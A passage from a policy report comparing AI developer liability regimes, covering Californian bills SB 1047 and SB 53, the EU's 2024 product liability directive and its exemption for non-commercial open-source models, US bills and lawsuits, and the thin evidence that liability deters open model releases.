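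The difference is considerable for the largest companies. By the same cost estimate, a model trained with 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the figure for GPT-6 Astra, would need about $1.3 billion of compute. Its developer could have faced about $130 million in penalties for a first violation of SB 1047, before any damages, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. Small developers gained almost nothing from the change because neither bill applied to them, although they may benefit if it makes a large company more willing to publish its model weights.

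### Strict liability in Europe

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) imposes strict liability for software, including AI systems, so a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. The directive has no compute or revenue threshold. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for national laws to implement it.

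The EU's new product liability directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, the law also covers medically recognised psychological harm and makes it easier for injured people to prove their case. It doesn't cover discrimination alone, so an applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring tool would need to use another law.

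The European Union's consolidated text protects open developers mainly by exempting free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply non-commercially. Suppose a company with 20 staff builds a medication app on the Swiss universities' free model, and a fault in the model leads the app to recommend a dangerous dose. If the universities supplied the model non-commercially, the patient can claim from the company, even though it didn't make the model, but not from the universities. This exemption protects the free supplier more than the American implant law of 1998 does, since that law protects a supplier of materials only if the materials were sound.

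The exemption depends on whether the model is supplied commercially, not on the size of the model or its developer. If the universities charged for the model, they would be liable alongside the company, as the makers of a component. They would also lose the exemption if they required personal data in exchange and used it for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. A start-up that charges €50 for a small model has the same strict liability as Google. The directive's one concession to small software firms is that they may agree with the maker of the finished product that it won't recover compensation from them, though the injured person can still sue them directly.

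Free releases by companies are harder to classify. The directive treats a free product as commercial if the company supplies it for business reasons, for example as part of a sponsorship campaign. A start-up that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services may therefore fall outside the exemption. According to heise online's *Software providers beware*, lawyers are still debating how far the exemption extends. It is also unclear whether a model counts as open-source software if its developer publishes the weights but keeps the training code and data secret.

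A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue for negligence. The European Commission's 2022 draft would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission said in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among the EU's legislators. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's own law, which is difficult for a small developer whose model people download in all 27 member states.

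### American bills and lawsuits

Two federal bills from 2025 would have opposite effects on AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective ones. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish documentation of how the systems work and where they fail. A university that already publishes such documentation could meet that condition with little extra work, but the protection wouldn't apply when an anonymous member of the public downloads and uses the model. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by 3 January.

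California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, proposed a shield much like Ball's, in which certification by an approved private body would help a developer defend itself in court. The state did enact AB 316, which stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system, so it covers a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model as well as OpenAI.

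The best-known injury suits concern chatbots that companies run on their own servers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims go ahead. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* brought a similar case that August over the death of their 16-year-old. California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state argues that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate and that it should have foreseen the attack. These defendants could all monitor and change their systems, which a publisher can't do with copies of a model that others have downloaded.

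Makers of small open models have faced lawsuits too, though over other kinds of harm. Artists sued Stability AI for copyright infringement in 2023 over Stable Diffusion, an image model with roughly a billion parameters. In October 2025 the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google for defamation, citing, among other things, false statements generated by Gemma, Google's family of small open-weight models. Neither defendant resembles a university group, and neither case is about whether a developer must pay when a stranger modifies its model and injures someone.

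### Predicted and demonstrated deterrence

Most of the evidence that liability deters AI developers consists of predictions. Lofgren expected developers to stop releasing open models under SB 1047. The letter that R Street published predicted that open models would be gradually phased out, but acknowledged that the bill banned no existing ones. The bill never took effect, so nobody could test these predictions.

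Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz gave one real example of a company holding a model back, Meta's decision in July 2024 not to release an advanced version of Llama in the EU. But in their letters both attributed the decision to European regulation, and Axios reported at the time that Meta's difficulty was with using Europeans' data under the GDPR. Andreessen Horowitz also cited Apple, but the news article behind that example is about the EU's competition rules for large technology companies. These cases show that rich companies will withhold products from a region because of legal uncertainty, but they aren't evidence about the effect of lawsuits after an accident.

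In November 2025, Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a website where people could try it, after Senator Marsha Blackburn said its output had defamed her. Google said that Gemma was meant for developers and that others had been using it to ask factual questions. Fear of a lawsuit may have contributed, but Google didn't give that as its reason. Developers could still download the model's weights.

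None of these companies has documented withholding an open model for fear of liability. That is weak evidence that it never happens, since a company has little reason to announce such a decision and a small group that quietly drops a release leaves no record. Researchers could measure how much liability harmmed innovation in medical implants by counting patents, but no one keeps a similar count of unpublished models.

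There is better evidence that ordinary tort law hasn't stopped open releases in general. It already applied when OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, when Amazon published Ergo in December 2026, and when people shared many smaller models on Hugging Face. But some of those people may not have thought about being sued, or may have had too little money to be worth suing.

Europe's new directive could allow a better test because it imposes strict liability on commercial suppliers of open models and exempts non-commercial ones. Researchers could compare the two groups before and after December 2026. If small companies began to publish fewer models in Europe while universities carried on as before, that would be fairly good evidence that the directive had deterred them. Researchers would still have to separate the directive's effect from that of the AI Act, whose rules for open models changed at other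 times.
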